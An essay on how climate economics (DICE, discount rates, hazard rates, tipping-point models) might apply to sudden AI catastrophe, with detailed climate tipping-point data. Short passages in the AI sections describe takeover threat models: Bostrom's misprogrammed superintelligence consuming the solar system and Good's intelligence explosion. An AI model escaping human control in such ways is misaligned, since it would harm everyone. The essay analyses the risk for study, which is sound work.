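# Tipping points, fat tails and irreversibility: what climate economics says about sudden AI catastrophe

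## Why compare climate catastrophe with AI catastrophe?

Climate economics studies how much people should spend to limit global warming, and how soon. Most of its work concerns gradual harm, a loss of income that grows a little with every fraction of a degree. A smaller part of the field deals with the harder problem of how to decide when a harm may be abrupt, far worse than anything on record and impossible to undo. Some researchers who study advanced AI fear a harm of this kind, in which people suddenly and permanently lose control of AI systems. Nobody has data on such an event, so one option is to borrow the methods economists built for climate change, another danger without precedent. Whether those methods apply to AI depends on how they work, and they all began as corrections to one standard model.

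### The standard model of climate policy

The model is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which the Yale economist William Nordhaus began to develop around 1990. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, describe the 2023 version. Underneath it is an ordinary theory of economic growth. The world produces output, consumes part of it and invests the rest. Production emits carbon dioxide, the gas accumulates, temperature rises, and the warming destroys some of the output. People can cut emissions, but that costs output too. What remains is

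Q = (1 − Λ) × (1 − Ω) × gross output,

where Λ is the share of output that goes on cutting emissions and Ω is the share that climate damage destroys. Cutting the first few percent of emissions is cheap and cutting the last few is dear. Eliminating all of them in 2020 would have taken 11 percent of world output, a figure that falls to 2.7 percent by 2100 as clean technology gets cheaper. For the damage side, the working-paper draft by Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, gives the formula with its number filled in:

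Ω = 0.003467 × T²,

where T is warming in degrees Celsius since 1765. Three degrees of warming therefore costs 3.1 percent of output, and 4.5 degrees costs 7.0 percent. Of the 3.1 percent, 1.6 points come from published damage studies, one point from a study of climate tipping points, and half a point is the modellers' own allowance for what the studies omit.

A computer then searches for the path of emissions cuts that gives the highest total welfare over the coming centuries. That path cuts emissions until avoiding one more tonne would cost more than the damage it would do. In DICE-2023, the best path leads to 2.6°C of warming in 2100, compared with 3.6°C under current policies. The gain is worth about $120 trillion, slightly less than one year of world output. The calculation also gives the social cost of carbon, which is the result governments use most. It is the value today of all the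 consumption that one extra tonne of carbon dioxide will destroy. Barrage and Nordhaus put it at $66 for a tonne emitted in 2020 under current policies.

### Curvature, discounting and the hazard rate

"Total welfare" hides most of the controversial choices. Economists assume that an extra dollar matters less to the rich than to the poor, and they write this as a utility function

U(c) = c^(1−η) / (1 − η),

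where c is consumption per person and η (eta) is the curvature (at η = 1 the formula becomes the logarithm of c). The value of an extra dollar is proportional to c^(−η). With η = 2, someone who consumes twice as much as a neighbour gets a quarter as much good from the same dollar.

Curvature matters for climate policy because the people whom warming will harm are likely to be richer than the people who pay to prevent it. Economists usually combine this with a plain preference for the present, ρ (rho), in a rule named after Frank Ramsey: the discount rate equals ρ + ηg, where g is the growth rate of consumption. In the 2023 draft ρ is 1 percent a year and η is 1.5. If consumption grows by 2 percent a year, the discount rate comes to 4 percent, and $100 of damage a century from now counts as about $2 today. At a discount rate of 1 percent it would count as $37. (The published version adds corrections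 for uncertain growth and for the riskiness of climate investments, and starts at 4.5 percent.)

The choice of discount rate has a large effect on climate policy. Barrage and Nordhaus's DICE model gives a social cost of carbon of $32 at a constant 5 percent and $485 at 1 percent, with the same climate assumptions. At a near-term rate of 2 percent, DICE gives $176, and a separate model in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (2022) gave $185. The US government was using $51 at the time. Much of the apparent disagreement about climate damage therefore comes from the choice of discount rate.

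Curvature also determines how people should treat risk. The standard rule, expected utility, multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. Suppose consumption is 100 and there is a 1 percent chance that it will collapse to 1. The average loss is only about 1 percent. But with η = 2, this gamble has the same expected utility as a certain consumption of about 50, so a planner with these preferences would give up as much as about half of all consumption to eliminate the risk. With η = 1, the planner would give up less than 5 percent.

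Barrage and Nordhaus use curvature (η) to compare generations, and they warn against confusing it with aversion to risk. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman, whose work on extreme warming is discussed below, uses a single η of about 2 for both. A value that is sensible for comparing rich and poor generations may be a poor guide to gambles with civilisation, and AI models that take η from climate models have the same problem.

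The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. At a hazard of 1 percent a month, the chance of getting through a year is 0.99 to the twelfth power, or 0.886, so the chance of catastrophe within the year is about 11 percent. This is a little under 12 percent because each month's risk applies only if the catastrophe has not already happened. Over ten years at the same hazard, the chance reaches 70 percent. If the catastrophe would leave no one alive, the hazard acts like an addition to the discount rate, since welfare ten years away counts only if someone is around to enjoy it.

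### What smooth damages leave out

In the DICE formula, damage in any year depends only on that year's temperature. There is no threshold beyond which a little more warming does much more harm, and if the temperature came back down, the damage would disappear. Even very high temperatures are survivable. In the 2023 draft, 6°C of warming reduces output by 12.5 percent, which an economy growing at 2 percent a year would make up in about seven years.

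Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge this. They fitted the formula to warming of up to 4°C, say it isn't suitable for higher temperatures, and attach a "warning label" to it in the draft. They include tipping points as a loss of one percentage point of output, spread smoothly along the damage curve. This counts the average cost but leaves out the event itself. Their results show how much a threshold could matter. The best path goes above 2°C partly because the damage curve has no kink there. When they impose 2°C as a hard limit, which they liken to a sharp kink in the curve, the social cost of carbon for 2020 rises from $50 to about $75.

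In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) thought that economists used a quadratic formula for climate damage only because it was familiar, and he proposed an exponential one that matches it at low temperatures. If both formulas are set to give a 3 percent loss at 3°C, both give about 8 percent at 5°C, but at 20°C the quadratic gives 58 percent and the exponential 74 percent. Weitzman conceded that he could not prove his curve was better, but added that nobody could disprove it either. Defenders of the climate-economy model DICE reply that its scenarios stay between 1 and 4°C for the first hundred years, so the curve's behaviour at 20°C hardly matters. That reply holds only if we can be confident that temperatures will stay in that range, and Weitzman argued that we should not be.

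Economists have answered the complaint with three tools. Models of tipping thresholds include a sudden jump in damage at a level of warming that nobody knows beforehand. The fat-tail argument concerns small probabilities of extreme outcomes. In its strongest form, Weitzman's "dismal theorem", the expected loss is infinite. Quasi-option value is the gain from keeping a choice open while waiting for better information.

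### The claim about AI, and the first comparisons

AI catastrophe here means the permanent loss of human control over advanced AI, up to and including human extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early statement of the idea in *Existential Risks* (2002), which uses that term for outcomes that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. One of his four categories, "bangs", covers relatively sudden extinctions, and one of its examples is a badly programmed superintelligence. Its makers ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The outcome is final because nobody is left to correct the mistake. It is sudden because Bostrom explicitly assumes that a large advantage in intellect would give the machine the power to act on its goals.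 The mathematician I. J. Good had described a possible mechanism for such speed in 1965, an intelligence explosion in which AI systems speed up AI progress by designing better AI systems. Bostrom's scenario is weak evidence, because it shows only that the outcome is conceivable and comes with no date or probability.

Bostrom's list of bangs also includes runaway global warming, so the pairing of the two catastrophes goes back at least to the first version of his paper, in 2001. He ranked the items roughly by how likely each was to cause extinction, with superintelligence fourth and runaway warming eleventh, but offered the order only as a basis for discussion. He classed moderate warming as a disaster that humanity could endure.

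In 2004 Richard Posner, a US appeals judge and law professor, published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*, which tried to apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to the largest risks. *The Big One* (Parson 2007), a long review of the book, reports that Posner examined asteroids, particle-accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism. He set super-intelligent machines aside because they would need decades of scientific advance to become a real threat. That argument depended on timing, and more than two decades have since passed. On climate, Posner judged the then-projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100 too small to justify the cost of stopping it, and worried about abrupt changes such as the collapse of ice sheets. Parson agreed that each of the four risks deserved more attention, but found that the common framework added little and that the persuasive arguments were specific to each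 risk. Using one set of equations for both climate and AI would probably add little for the same reason.

Weitzman's 2009 paper also makes the comparison, in one sentence. He listed "nightmare scenarios" perhaps comparable to catastrophic climate change, including biotechnology, asteroids, pandemics, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems". He did not feel that any was nearly as critical as climate, but admitted that this was perhaps "little more than raw intuition". He gave reasons for two of them, biotechnology and asteroids. Evolution has already tried countless genetic combinations, so engineered crops are unlikely to overrun wild plants. Astronomers know enough about orbits and past collisions to establish that the chance of a large impact is tiny, thousands of times smaller than his rough 1 percent for warming above 20°C. He had no such reassurance about climate, since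 nobody had ever put so much greenhouse gas into the air so quickly.

Weitzman gave no reason for dismissing the risk from computers, so that dismissal has less support than his dismissals of the other two risks. His test was how tightly theory and past observation together bound the worst case. By that test, a runaway AI looks more like climate change than like an asteroid, because there are no past cases to count and no established theory that caps the damage. Weitzman did not draw this conclusion, and the lack of a bound is not evidence that the danger is large.

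Climate and AI catastrophes are also worth studying together even where they differ. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck argue that each possible global catastrophe is a background risk that changes which other risks are worth taking. Conventional cost-benefit analysis can break down when it takes global disasters one at a time, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the article. On that view, the right amount to spend on climate depends in part on how dangerous AI is, and vice versa.

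### Abrupt, extreme, irreversible

Discussions of climate and AI catastrophe tend to conflate the size, speed and permanence of a harm. Posner, whom Weitzman quotes, combines size and speed when he defines a catastrophe as an improbable event whose harm would be "so great and sudden as to seem discontinuous with the flow of events" before it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein separates size from permanence. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein 2006) proposes that regulators pay for an option to prevent a harm later if it is irreversible and poorly understood, and take special precautions against it if the worst case is catastrophic. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein 2008) observes that every loss, even an afternoon spent on tennis instead of work, is irreversible in the trivial sense that time runs one way. Sunstein thinks that people who worry about irreversibility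 mean either that an action closes off choices they may later want, which he takes to be the climate case, or that nothing else can replace the kind of thing lost, as with an extinct species.

An event can have some of these properties without the others. A world war fought with conventional weapons would be extreme and could start within days, yet Bostrom counts it as endurable because humanity could recover. The extinction of an obscure beetle is permanent but barely affects the economy. Weitzman's worst temperatures would take a couple of centuries to arrive, and he notes that climate catastrophe develops more slowly than some others. That leaves more room for learning and correction, though less than it seems, because the climate takes a long time to respond to gases already in the air. Bostrom uses the term "whimpers" for futures that go wrong gradually and irrevocably.

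The three properties also matter for different decisions. Abruptness affects whether anyone gets a warning in time to act, extremity affects how much it is worth paying to avoid the harm, and irreversibility affects when to pay. The claim about AI combines all three, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence of the others. A sudden jump in what AI systems can do would not show that people could never regain control of them, and the permanence of extinction does not make it likely to come without warning. Each property needs its own test, and climate is the place to start because researchers can check the theory against the planet's past.

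## How sudden and how permanent are climate tipping points?

Climate scientists use "tipping point" in a narrower sense than newspapers do. *Tipping elements in the Earth's climate system* (Lenton, Held and colleagues, 2008) defines it as a critical threshold at which a very small push can change the state or future course of a system. The paper coined "tipping element" for a part of the Earth system, about 1,000 kilometres across or more, that may pass such a threshold. Its first list had nine entries, including the Greenland ice sheet, the Amazon rainforest and Arctic summer sea ice.

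Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues (2022), in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*, tightened the definition of a tipping point to a change in part of the climate that becomes self-perpetuating beyond a certain level of warming and has substantial, widespread effects. Their definition does not require the change to be fast or permanent. Global Tipping Points' *Key concepts* (2023) explicitly allows for slow tipping points and ones that people could reverse. Some scientists reserve the term for changes that are both abrupt and irreversible, which would exclude the collapse of an ice sheet. A simple equation shows why tipping is usually hard to undo and why it need not be quick.

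### The simplest case

The equation is

dx/dt = a + x − x³.

x is the state of the system, a is the outside driver, and dx/dt is the speed at which x changes. For an ice sheet, x could be the amount of ice lost and a the amount of warming, both measured from some midpoint so that they can be negative. The term x is a feedback that pushes the system further in the direction it has already moved. The term −x³ is a restraint that is weak near the midpoint but stronger than the feedback far from it.

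The system rests wherever the right-hand side is zero. With a = 0, that happens at x = −1, 0 and 1. A small nudge away from one of these states grows or shrinks at the rate 1 − 3x². At −1 and 1 the rate is −2, so the nudge dies away. At 0 the rate is +1, so the nudge grows. The system therefore has two stable states with an unstable one between them, like two valleys on either side of a ridge.

Suppose the system starts in the lower valley, at x = −1, and a rises slowly. At a = 0.2 the stable state has moved only to −0.88, but the ridge has moved from 0 to −0.21. The two meet at x = −0.58, when a reaches 2/(3√3), or about 0.385. Beyond that value the lower valley no longer exists, and the system moves to the only remaining stable state, near x = 1.15. Mathematicians call this a fold bifurcation. Raising a from 0 to the threshold moves the system by 0.42, and a slight further rise moves it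 by 1.73.

If a then returns to 0, the system slides from 1.15 to 1 and stays there, although it sat at −1 when a was 0 before. To get it back, someone would have to lower a below −0.385, where the upper valley disappears. For any value of a between −0.385 and 0.385, the state of the system depends on its history as well as on the driver, which is called hysteresis. The damage formula in DICE does not depend on history in this way.

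As Greenland's ice sheet melts, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster. Ice can grow to cover the whole island only when the world is less than about 0.3 to 0.5°C warmer than before industrialisation, according to the models and geological records that Armstrong McKay and colleagues reviewed. Ice that has already formed can survive above that level, and their best estimate of the threshold for collapse is 1.5°C of warming. Between those temperatures, whether Greenland has a full ice sheet appears to depend on whether it had one before.

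A feedback does not guarantee a tipping point. Suppose the x in the equation is replaced by bx, where b is the strength of the feedback minus whatever damps it. If b is zero or negative, there is only one resting state for each value of a, and the system follows the driver up and back down. Arctic summer sea ice behaves like this. Open water is darker than ice and absorbs more heat, which speeds the melting, but the ice also sheds heat, and the loss has so far increased linearly with cumulative emissions. Armstrong McKay and colleagues therefore took it off the list. In some systems, change can also perpetuate itself without two stable states, and reversing the warming can then reverse the change.

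The equation's unit of time could be a year for one system and a thousand years for another, and the hysteresis would be the same. The strength of the feedback determines whether a change is permanent, but how fast it happens depends on the physics of the particular system.

### Tipping by level, by rate and by noise

In the example, the system tips because the driver reaches a critical level, but a random shock can tip a system before then. A shock would have to move x by 1 to carry it over the ridge at a = 0, but a shock of 0.11 is enough at a = 0.38. Similarly, a hot year or a severe drought can tip a weakened forest or reef that would have withstood it when healthy. The University of Exeter's *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* (2025), the work of 160 researchers, treats the unusual heat of recent years as a variation that might trigger a tipping point but is not one itself.

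A driver can also tip a system by changing too fast, even if every level it passes through is safe. A standard example is

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ,

where λ is the driver and μ is a positive constant. If λ stays fixed at any value at all, the system has a stable state at x = −λ − √μ. If λ rises steadily at a rate r, that state keeps moving, and the system has to chase it. Let y = x + λ, the position relative to the moving driver. Then dy/dt = y² − μ + r, which has a resting point only while r is no greater than μ. Above that rate the system falls behind and runs away.

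Permafrost, the frozen ground of the far north, may be vulnerable to rapid warming. Microbes give off heat as they break down thawed soil, and if the ground warms quickly enough, the heat may build up faster than it escapes. Scientists call this the compost-bomb instability. Armstrong McKay and colleagues cite rapid regional warming of more than 9°C, equivalent to about 5°C globally, as a possible trigger. The dieback of northern forests may also depend on the pace of warming, and corals may be able to adapt if the sea warms slowly. A temperature limit such as the one in the Paris Agreement protects less well against rapid warming than against critical temperatures, because the world can reach the same temperature quickly or slowly.

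### Thresholds and transition times

Armstrong McKay and colleagues reviewed the evidence published since 2008 from geological records, observations and models, and identified sixteen tipping elements. Nine affect the whole Earth system and seven matter mainly to particular regions. The table gives their estimates for twelve of them. Thresholds are in degrees of global warming above the preindustrial level, with ranges in brackets.

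| Element and change | Threshold, °C | Transition time, years | Effect on global temperature, °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs, die-off | 1.5 (1.0 to 2.0) | 10 | negligible |
| Greenland ice sheet, collapse | 1.5 (0.8 to 3.0) | 10,000 (1,000 to 15,000) | +0.13 |
| West Antarctic ice sheet, collapse | 1.5 (1.0 to 3.0) | 2,000 (500 to 13,000) | +0.05 |
| Northern permafrost, abrupt thaw | 1.5 (1.0 to 2.3) | 200 (100 to 300) | +0.04 per degree of warming by 2100 |
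| Labrador and Irminger Seas, end of deep mixing | 1.8 (1.1 to 3.8) | 10 (5 to 50) | −0.5 |
| Mountain glaciers, loss | 2.0 (1.5 to 3.0) | 200 (50 to 1,000) | +0.08 |
| East Antarctic basins below sea level, collapse | 3.0 (2.0 to 6.0) | 2,000 (500 to 10,000) | +0.05 |
| Amazon rainforest, dieback | 3.5 (2.0 to 6.0) | 100 (50 to 200) | +0.1 (partial) to +0.2 (total) |
| Northern permafrost, collapse | 4.0 (3.0 to 6.0) | 50 (10 to 300) | +0.2 to +0.4 |
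| Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC), collapse | 4.0 (1.4 to 8.0) | 50 (15 to 300) | −0.5 |
| Arctic winter sea ice, collapse | 6.3 (4.5 to 8.7) | 20 (10 to 100) | +0.6 |
| East Antarctic ice sheet, main body, collapse | 7.5 (5.0 to 10.0) | more than 10,000 | +0.6 |

The transition times range from a decade to more than ten thousand years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, has used "abrupt" for a change that takes a few decades or less and lasts at least as long. By that standard coral die-off is abrupt, the loss of the Amazon probably isn't, and the collapse of the Greenland ice sheet is much too slow. But an ice sheet can become committed to collapse long before the collapse is complete. The Thwaites glacier in West Antarctica rests on rock below sea level, and when Armstrong McKay and colleagues wrote, its edge on the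 seabed was about 30 kilometres from an underwater ridge and retreating at about a kilometre a year. Past such a ridge the bed slopes down inland, so as the edge retreats, the ice there gets thicker and more of it flows out. A few decades of retreat could therefore determine what happens to the ice over the following two thousand years.

The thresholds are expert judgments based on a mixed literature. Confidence is high for the Greenland, West Antarctic and coral thresholds and low for the Amazon, the AMOC and permafrost collapse. The estimates have also changed a good deal, with the West Antarctic range falling from 3.5–5.5°C in 2008 to 1–3°C now. Armstrong McKay and colleagues call a tipping point "likely" once warming passes their central estimate, which is a lower bar than the IPCC's 66 percent. Six tipping points become likely between 1.5 and 2°C by their definition, but there might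 be fewer by the IPCC's.

### Corals, the AMOC and the Amazon since 2022

The University of Exeter's report updates this picture, but it is not an independent check, because Timothy Lenton, the lead author in 2008, led it and David Armstrong McKay co-edited its section on Earth system risks. The report's main finding is that warm-water coral reefs are crossing their tipping point now, with the world about 1.4°C warmer than before industrialisation. The central estimate of their tipping point has fallen from 1.5°C to 1.2°C, and the top of the range from 2°C to 1.5°C.

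McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta (2025) acknowledge in *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A* that warming had already passed 1.2°C in 2023, when an earlier edition did not make the claim. By 2025, there was also the prospect of soon passing the upper estimate of 1.5°C. The year 2024 was above 1.5°C, and between 2023 and 2025 a global bleaching event exposed more than 80 percent of reefs to damaging heat. Corals under such heat expel the algae they live on, and often die. The University of Exeter report puts the chance that reefs will tip at more than 99 percent even if warming stops at 1.5°C. This figure is less impressive than it looks because it largely restates the new upper bound of 1.5°C, which was only the middle of the 2022 range.

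McField and colleagues also say that reefs decline at different speeds and that some refuges may survive. Reefs do not all tip at once worldwide, but many local thresholds are close enough together that large regions cross them at about the same time, which is why Armstrong McKay and colleagues classed reefs as a regional tipping element. Reefs provide strong evidence of rapid ecological loss, but much weaker evidence about how a single planetary system, such as an ocean current, would behave.

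The AMOC is such a system. It carries warm, salty water north through the Atlantic, where the water cools, sinks and returns south at depth. The salt makes the northern water dense enough to sink, so the current helps to sustain itself. Rain and meltwater dilute the salt and can weaken the loop. Geological records show that the AMOC has switched between strong and weak states several times. If it collapsed, the North Atlantic region could cool by 4 to 10°C even as the rest of the world warmed.

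The AMOC had the widest temperature range on the list in the 2022 assessment, and the IPCC had judged a collapse this century unlikely, with medium confidence. According to the University of Exeter report, deep winter mixing in the northern Atlantic collapses before 2050 in many of the latest climate models, and the AMOC then declines to a weak state without a deep circulation. The report warns of a risk of collapse below 2°C, which is consistent with the 2022 range, whose lower end was 1.4°C. It also cannot rule out that the tipping point has already passed, because the observational record is short and the models have known biases. In 2022 those biases seemed to make the AMOC look too stable, which is a reason for worry but does not show when a collapse might happen.

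The new warning about the Amazon concerns the combined effect of warming and deforestation. The forest recycles about a third of its own rainfall, so losing trees dries out the trees that remain. The 2022 threshold of 3.5°C left out deforestation, while the University of Exeter report includes it and gives a range of 1.5 to 2°C for large-scale degradation. People had cleared about 17 percent of the forest by 2022, and some researchers put the danger level as low as 20 to 25 percent when combined with warming. Governments can lower the risk by protecting trees, even if global temperature keeps rising.

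### Going past a threshold and coming back

A system can cross a threshold without tipping if the change is reversed soon enough. Suppose the system in the equation is at rest at x = −1 with a = 0, and a then jumps to 0.485, which is 0.1 beyond the threshold, and stays there. The system drifts upwards, slows down near −0.58, where the lower valley used to be, and reaches x = 0 after about 5.5 units of time. If a returns to 0 before then, the system falls back to −1, but if a returns later, it continues to 1. With an overshoot of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the time available to reverse the change is about 22 units.

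The length of a unit depends on the system. If it is a decade, the larger overshoot leaves 55 years to turn back, and if it is a century, 550. Slow systems therefore allow more time to reverse an overshoot. Armstrong McKay and colleagues think that Greenland and West Antarctica might avoid collapse if the temperature returns below 1.5°C soon enough, probably within decades, though they stress that nobody knows the limit well. Reefs respond within about ten years, which leaves little time to turn back. According to the University of Exeter report, keeping working reefs at any meaningful scale requires a return below 1.2°C after a minimal overshoot, and eventually to 1°C.

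Temporarily crossing a tipping threshold does not necessarily cause irreversible change, which gives policymakers some leeway. But a government that relies on that leeway would have to remove carbon dioxide from the air on a vast scale to cool the planet again, without knowing precisely how long the overshoot can safely last.

### How bad could the worst case be?

Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, argue that scientists have barely studied the worst outcomes of climate change. Of the 2,143 papers in a review of research on climate and health, only 189 discussed extreme effects or systemic risks such as famine and conflict at any length. To make the subject easier to study, Kemp and colleagues define global catastrophic risk as the probability of losing a quarter of the world's population, together with severe disruption of systems such as food supply, within years or decades.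 They treat extinction risk as a separate category. They don't estimate the probability of either, and mainly argue for more research.

They are concerned partly because climate change played a role in all five mass extinctions, and carbon is now entering the air at a speed without geological precedent. They also cite projections that, under a medium-high emissions scenario with rapid population growth, about 2 billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with 30 million today. In the regions that grow most of the world's maize, the yearly chance of a production loss above 10 percent rises from 7 percent at 2°C of warming to 86 percent at 4°C. Such shocks might trigger wars or state failure, or leave humanity unable to recover from another disaster such as a nuclear war.

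The researcher John Halstead and others, by contrast, find no route from the known tipping points to human extinction. The table above supports them well. The elements that act within decades have limited effects on global temperature. Dieback of the whole Amazon and collapse of the permafrost would together add about 0.6°C of warming by the highest estimates, and a collapse of the AMOC would cool the world. The biggest physical change would be some 55 metres of sea-level rise if warming stayed above 5°C for centuries, but it would be slow enough that people could move away from the coast, at enormous cost. The figure of 2 billion people in extreme heat measures exposure, not deaths, since people already live at such temperatures.

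The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Halstead's argument concerns physical routes to extinction, while Kemp and colleagues worry mostly about what societies would do to each other under stress. Halstead has the stronger case on the physical question. The evidence on the social question is thin both ways, and the failure to find a route to extinction is weak evidence that none exists when few people have looked. Even so, losing a quarter of humanity would be horrific but would leave 6 billion people alive to rebuild. The known tipping points are often permanent, and a few are fast, but none is known to cause human extinction, so climate matches that part of the AI claim least well.

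Two things could upset this judgment. First, Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimated each element separately, but most links between elements are destabilising, so tipping one makes another more likely to tip. Adding up the separate effects may therefore understate the total, though scientists are unsure how strong the links are and, in some cases, whether they stabilise or destabilise. Second, the people most exposed may depend on an element that science understands poorly. According to Global Tipping Points' *Earth System Tipping Point Risks* (2025), disruption of the monsoons would endanger more people than any other tipping point, because more than 3 billion people in South and Southeast Asia rely on them. But Armstrong McKay and colleagues had moved the Indian monsoon to their list of uncertain cases for lack of evidence that warming would push it over a threshold.

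The other is a tipping point missing from the list, the break-up of the low cloud decks that shade the subtropical oceans. In one set of simulations that Kemp and colleagues cite, the clouds break up at a high concentration of carbon dioxide, and the world warms by a further 8°C. They note that emissions could bring carbon dioxide close to that concentration by the end of the century. Armstrong McKay and colleagues put the break-up beyond about 6°C of warming, based on a single model, and considered even 5°C very unlikely this century. If other models reproduced the result at lower temperatures, the reassuring sum of 0.6°C would no longer describe the worst case.

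## How do economists weigh a threshold whose position is unknown?

A planner who knew exactly where a climate threshold lay could weigh the cost of stopping short of it against the damage from crossing it. But its position is uncertain, and some estimated ranges are several degrees wide, so economists assign a probability to tipping. In some models this probability depends on how warm the world is, and in others on how much warmer it is getting.

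### Danger that depends on the level

The economist Maureen Cropper began this line of research in 1976 with a model of pollution that could end in catastrophe. According to *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts* (Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener, 2010), the model assumes that the critical level of pollution is unknown, that the chance of crossing it rises with the amount of pollution, and that utility falls to zero afterwards. William Reed later made such problems easier to solve by using a hazard rate, and Clarke and Reed applied his method to pollution in 1994.

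For climate, the method works as follows. Let λ(T) be the hazard rate at temperature T. The chance S that nothing has happened yet shrinks at that rate, so dS/dt = −λ(T) × S. The planner then chooses emissions to maximise

∫ e^(−ρt) × S(t) × [u(t) + λ(T) × V₁] dt,

where u(t) is the utility of consumption at time t and V₁ is the value of carrying on as well as possible after the catastrophe. The random date of the catastrophe has dropped out of the problem. Utility at each moment counts in proportion to the chance that the world is still intact, and the value of the damaged world counts in proportion to the chance of entering it at that moment.

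If λ, the annual chance of catastrophe, is 1 percent at 2°C, twenty years at that temperature carry an 18 percent chance of catastrophe and a hundred years carry 63 percent. Surviving the first twenty years does not make the next twenty safer. The only remedy in the model is to cool the planet to a temperature with a lower λ. This is a state hazard, a danger that accumulates for as long as a system stays at a given level, and that level could also be one of AI capability.

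### Danger that comes from moving

In 1996, Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel instead assumed a threshold at a fixed but unknown level, which the world has evidently not crossed yet. Every level the world has already reached must then be safe. The danger is a step hazard, because it exists only while the world is moving to a higher level.

Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, built the idea into a 2007 version of DICE, and published the work in a journal as *Watch Your Step* (2014). They assume that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between the highest temperature so far, T, and an upper limit, T̄. The chance that warming from T to a higher temperature T′ triggers the tipping point is then

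h = (T′ − T) / (T̄ − T),

and if T′ is no higher than T, the chance is zero.

Suppose a threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 1.5 to 4°C, and the world is now at 1.5°C. Warming to 2.0°C covers a fifth of that range, so it carries a 20 percent chance of tipping. If nothing happens, the threshold must lie between 2.0 and 4°C, and the next half degree carries a 25 percent chance. If warming continues without tipping, the chances for the remaining half degrees are 33, 50 and finally 100 percent. Seen from the start, every half degree has the same 20 percent chance of containing the threshold. The chance rises along the way because each half degree passed safely narrows the range where the threshold could be.

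That inference assumes that there is a threshold below 4°C. If there is a 50 percent chance that there is none, the first half degree carries a 10 percent chance of tipping, the next 11 percent and the one after that 12.5 percent. A world that reaches 3°C without tipping can then be 71 percent confident that there is no threshold below 4°C. Warming without tipping can therefore be alarming or reassuring, depending on how sure people were beforehand that a threshold existed. Lemoine and Traeger's base case sets the upper limit of the threshold's range at 4.27°C, well above the 3.3°C at which their model's best path would peak if there were no tipping points. They point out that the probability in the part of the range that the world never reaches works like a chance that no tipping point exists.

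### What stopping achieves

While the world is warming, the two kinds of hazard can look the same. Suppose the temperature rises from 1.5°C by 0.025°C a year, and the threshold is again equally likely to be anywhere up to 4°C. The chance of tipping is 1 percent in the first year and 20 percent over the twenty years to 2.0°C. A constant state hazard of 1 percent a year gives 18 percent over the same period. Someone who lived through those twenty years without a catastrophe could not tell which hazard the world had faced. If warming then stops at 2.0°C, the step hazard ends, but the state hazard still leaves a 63 percent chance of catastrophe over the next century.

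The speed of warming also matters differently in the two kinds of model. With a step hazard, going from 1.5 to 2.5°C carries a 40 percent chance of tipping whether it takes twenty years or two hundred, so slower warming only delays the danger. With a state hazard, the risk depends on the time spent at each temperature, so a short time at 2.5°C can be safer than a long time at 2°C. Neither kind of model covers systems such as permafrost that may tip because warming is too fast.

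Lemoine and Traeger worked out that under a step hazard, the next tonne of carbon dioxide does far more expected damage than the last when the world is at the highest temperature known to be safe, because it raises the temperature to an untested level. When they assumed that temperature responds immediately to carbon dioxide, the best policy was to let the temperature rise to a certain level and hold it there for most of a century.

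The real climate responds to carbon dioxide with a delay. In the full model, which includes this delay, the temperature keeps rising for some time after the concentration of carbon dioxide stops rising, and it peaks only once the concentration is already falling. A government that stabilised the concentration would therefore still reach untried temperatures for a while, so a step hazard would look to it much like a state hazard. The long plateau also disappears from the best policy. Holding the temperature constant after the peak would usually mean letting emissions rise again, and by then cutting them is cheap enough that letting them rise isn't worthwhile.

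Slow tipping elements pose a separate problem. Lemoine and Traeger's planner finds out at once whether the world has crossed the threshold, but an ice sheet that takes two thousand years to collapse shows no clear sign at first, so a temperature can seem safe for decades when it is not. Tankov (2025) models this uncertainty by assuming that nobody knows how much more carbon the world can emit before tipping and that noisy measurements obscure whether it has already tipped. The best policy alternates between strong and weak periods as people revise their estimate of the probability that the world has tipped. This result depends partly on Tankov's assumption that people are reluctant to cut emissions until the tipping point has occurred.

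Climate tipping is a step hazard if it happens at a critical level. It is a state hazard if random shocks cause it, because a system near its threshold meets more shocks the longer it stays there. Lemoine and Traeger exclude the second kind by assuming that yearly temperature fluctuations cannot trigger tipping. A coral reef or a dried-out forest probably faces both. The weakest part of the step-hazard models is the assumption that a temperature is safe because the world has already been there, which is also why stopping warming looks so effective in them.

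### When a possible catastrophe calls for less caution

It seems obvious that the threat of a catastrophe should make people more careful. Reed found that it may not, and Polasky and colleagues worked out why, using a fishery as their example. The stock of fish, s, grows by G(s) a year. The owner wants the catch with the highest present value. Without any risk, the best stock satisfies

G′(s) = r,

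where r is the discount rate. The owner leaves fish in the sea up to the point where one more would add no more to future catches than the money from selling it would earn in the bank.

Now suppose that the system may suddenly shift for the worse. The shift could wipe out the fish, or it could leave them alive but make them grow more slowly. The owner may have no influence over the chance of a shift, or the chance may rise as the stock falls. The best response differs in each combination:

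| | Owner cannot affect the chance | Chance rises as the stock falls |
|---|---|---|
| Shift destroys the stock | Fish more | Could go either way |
| Shift slows the stock's growth | No change | Fish less |

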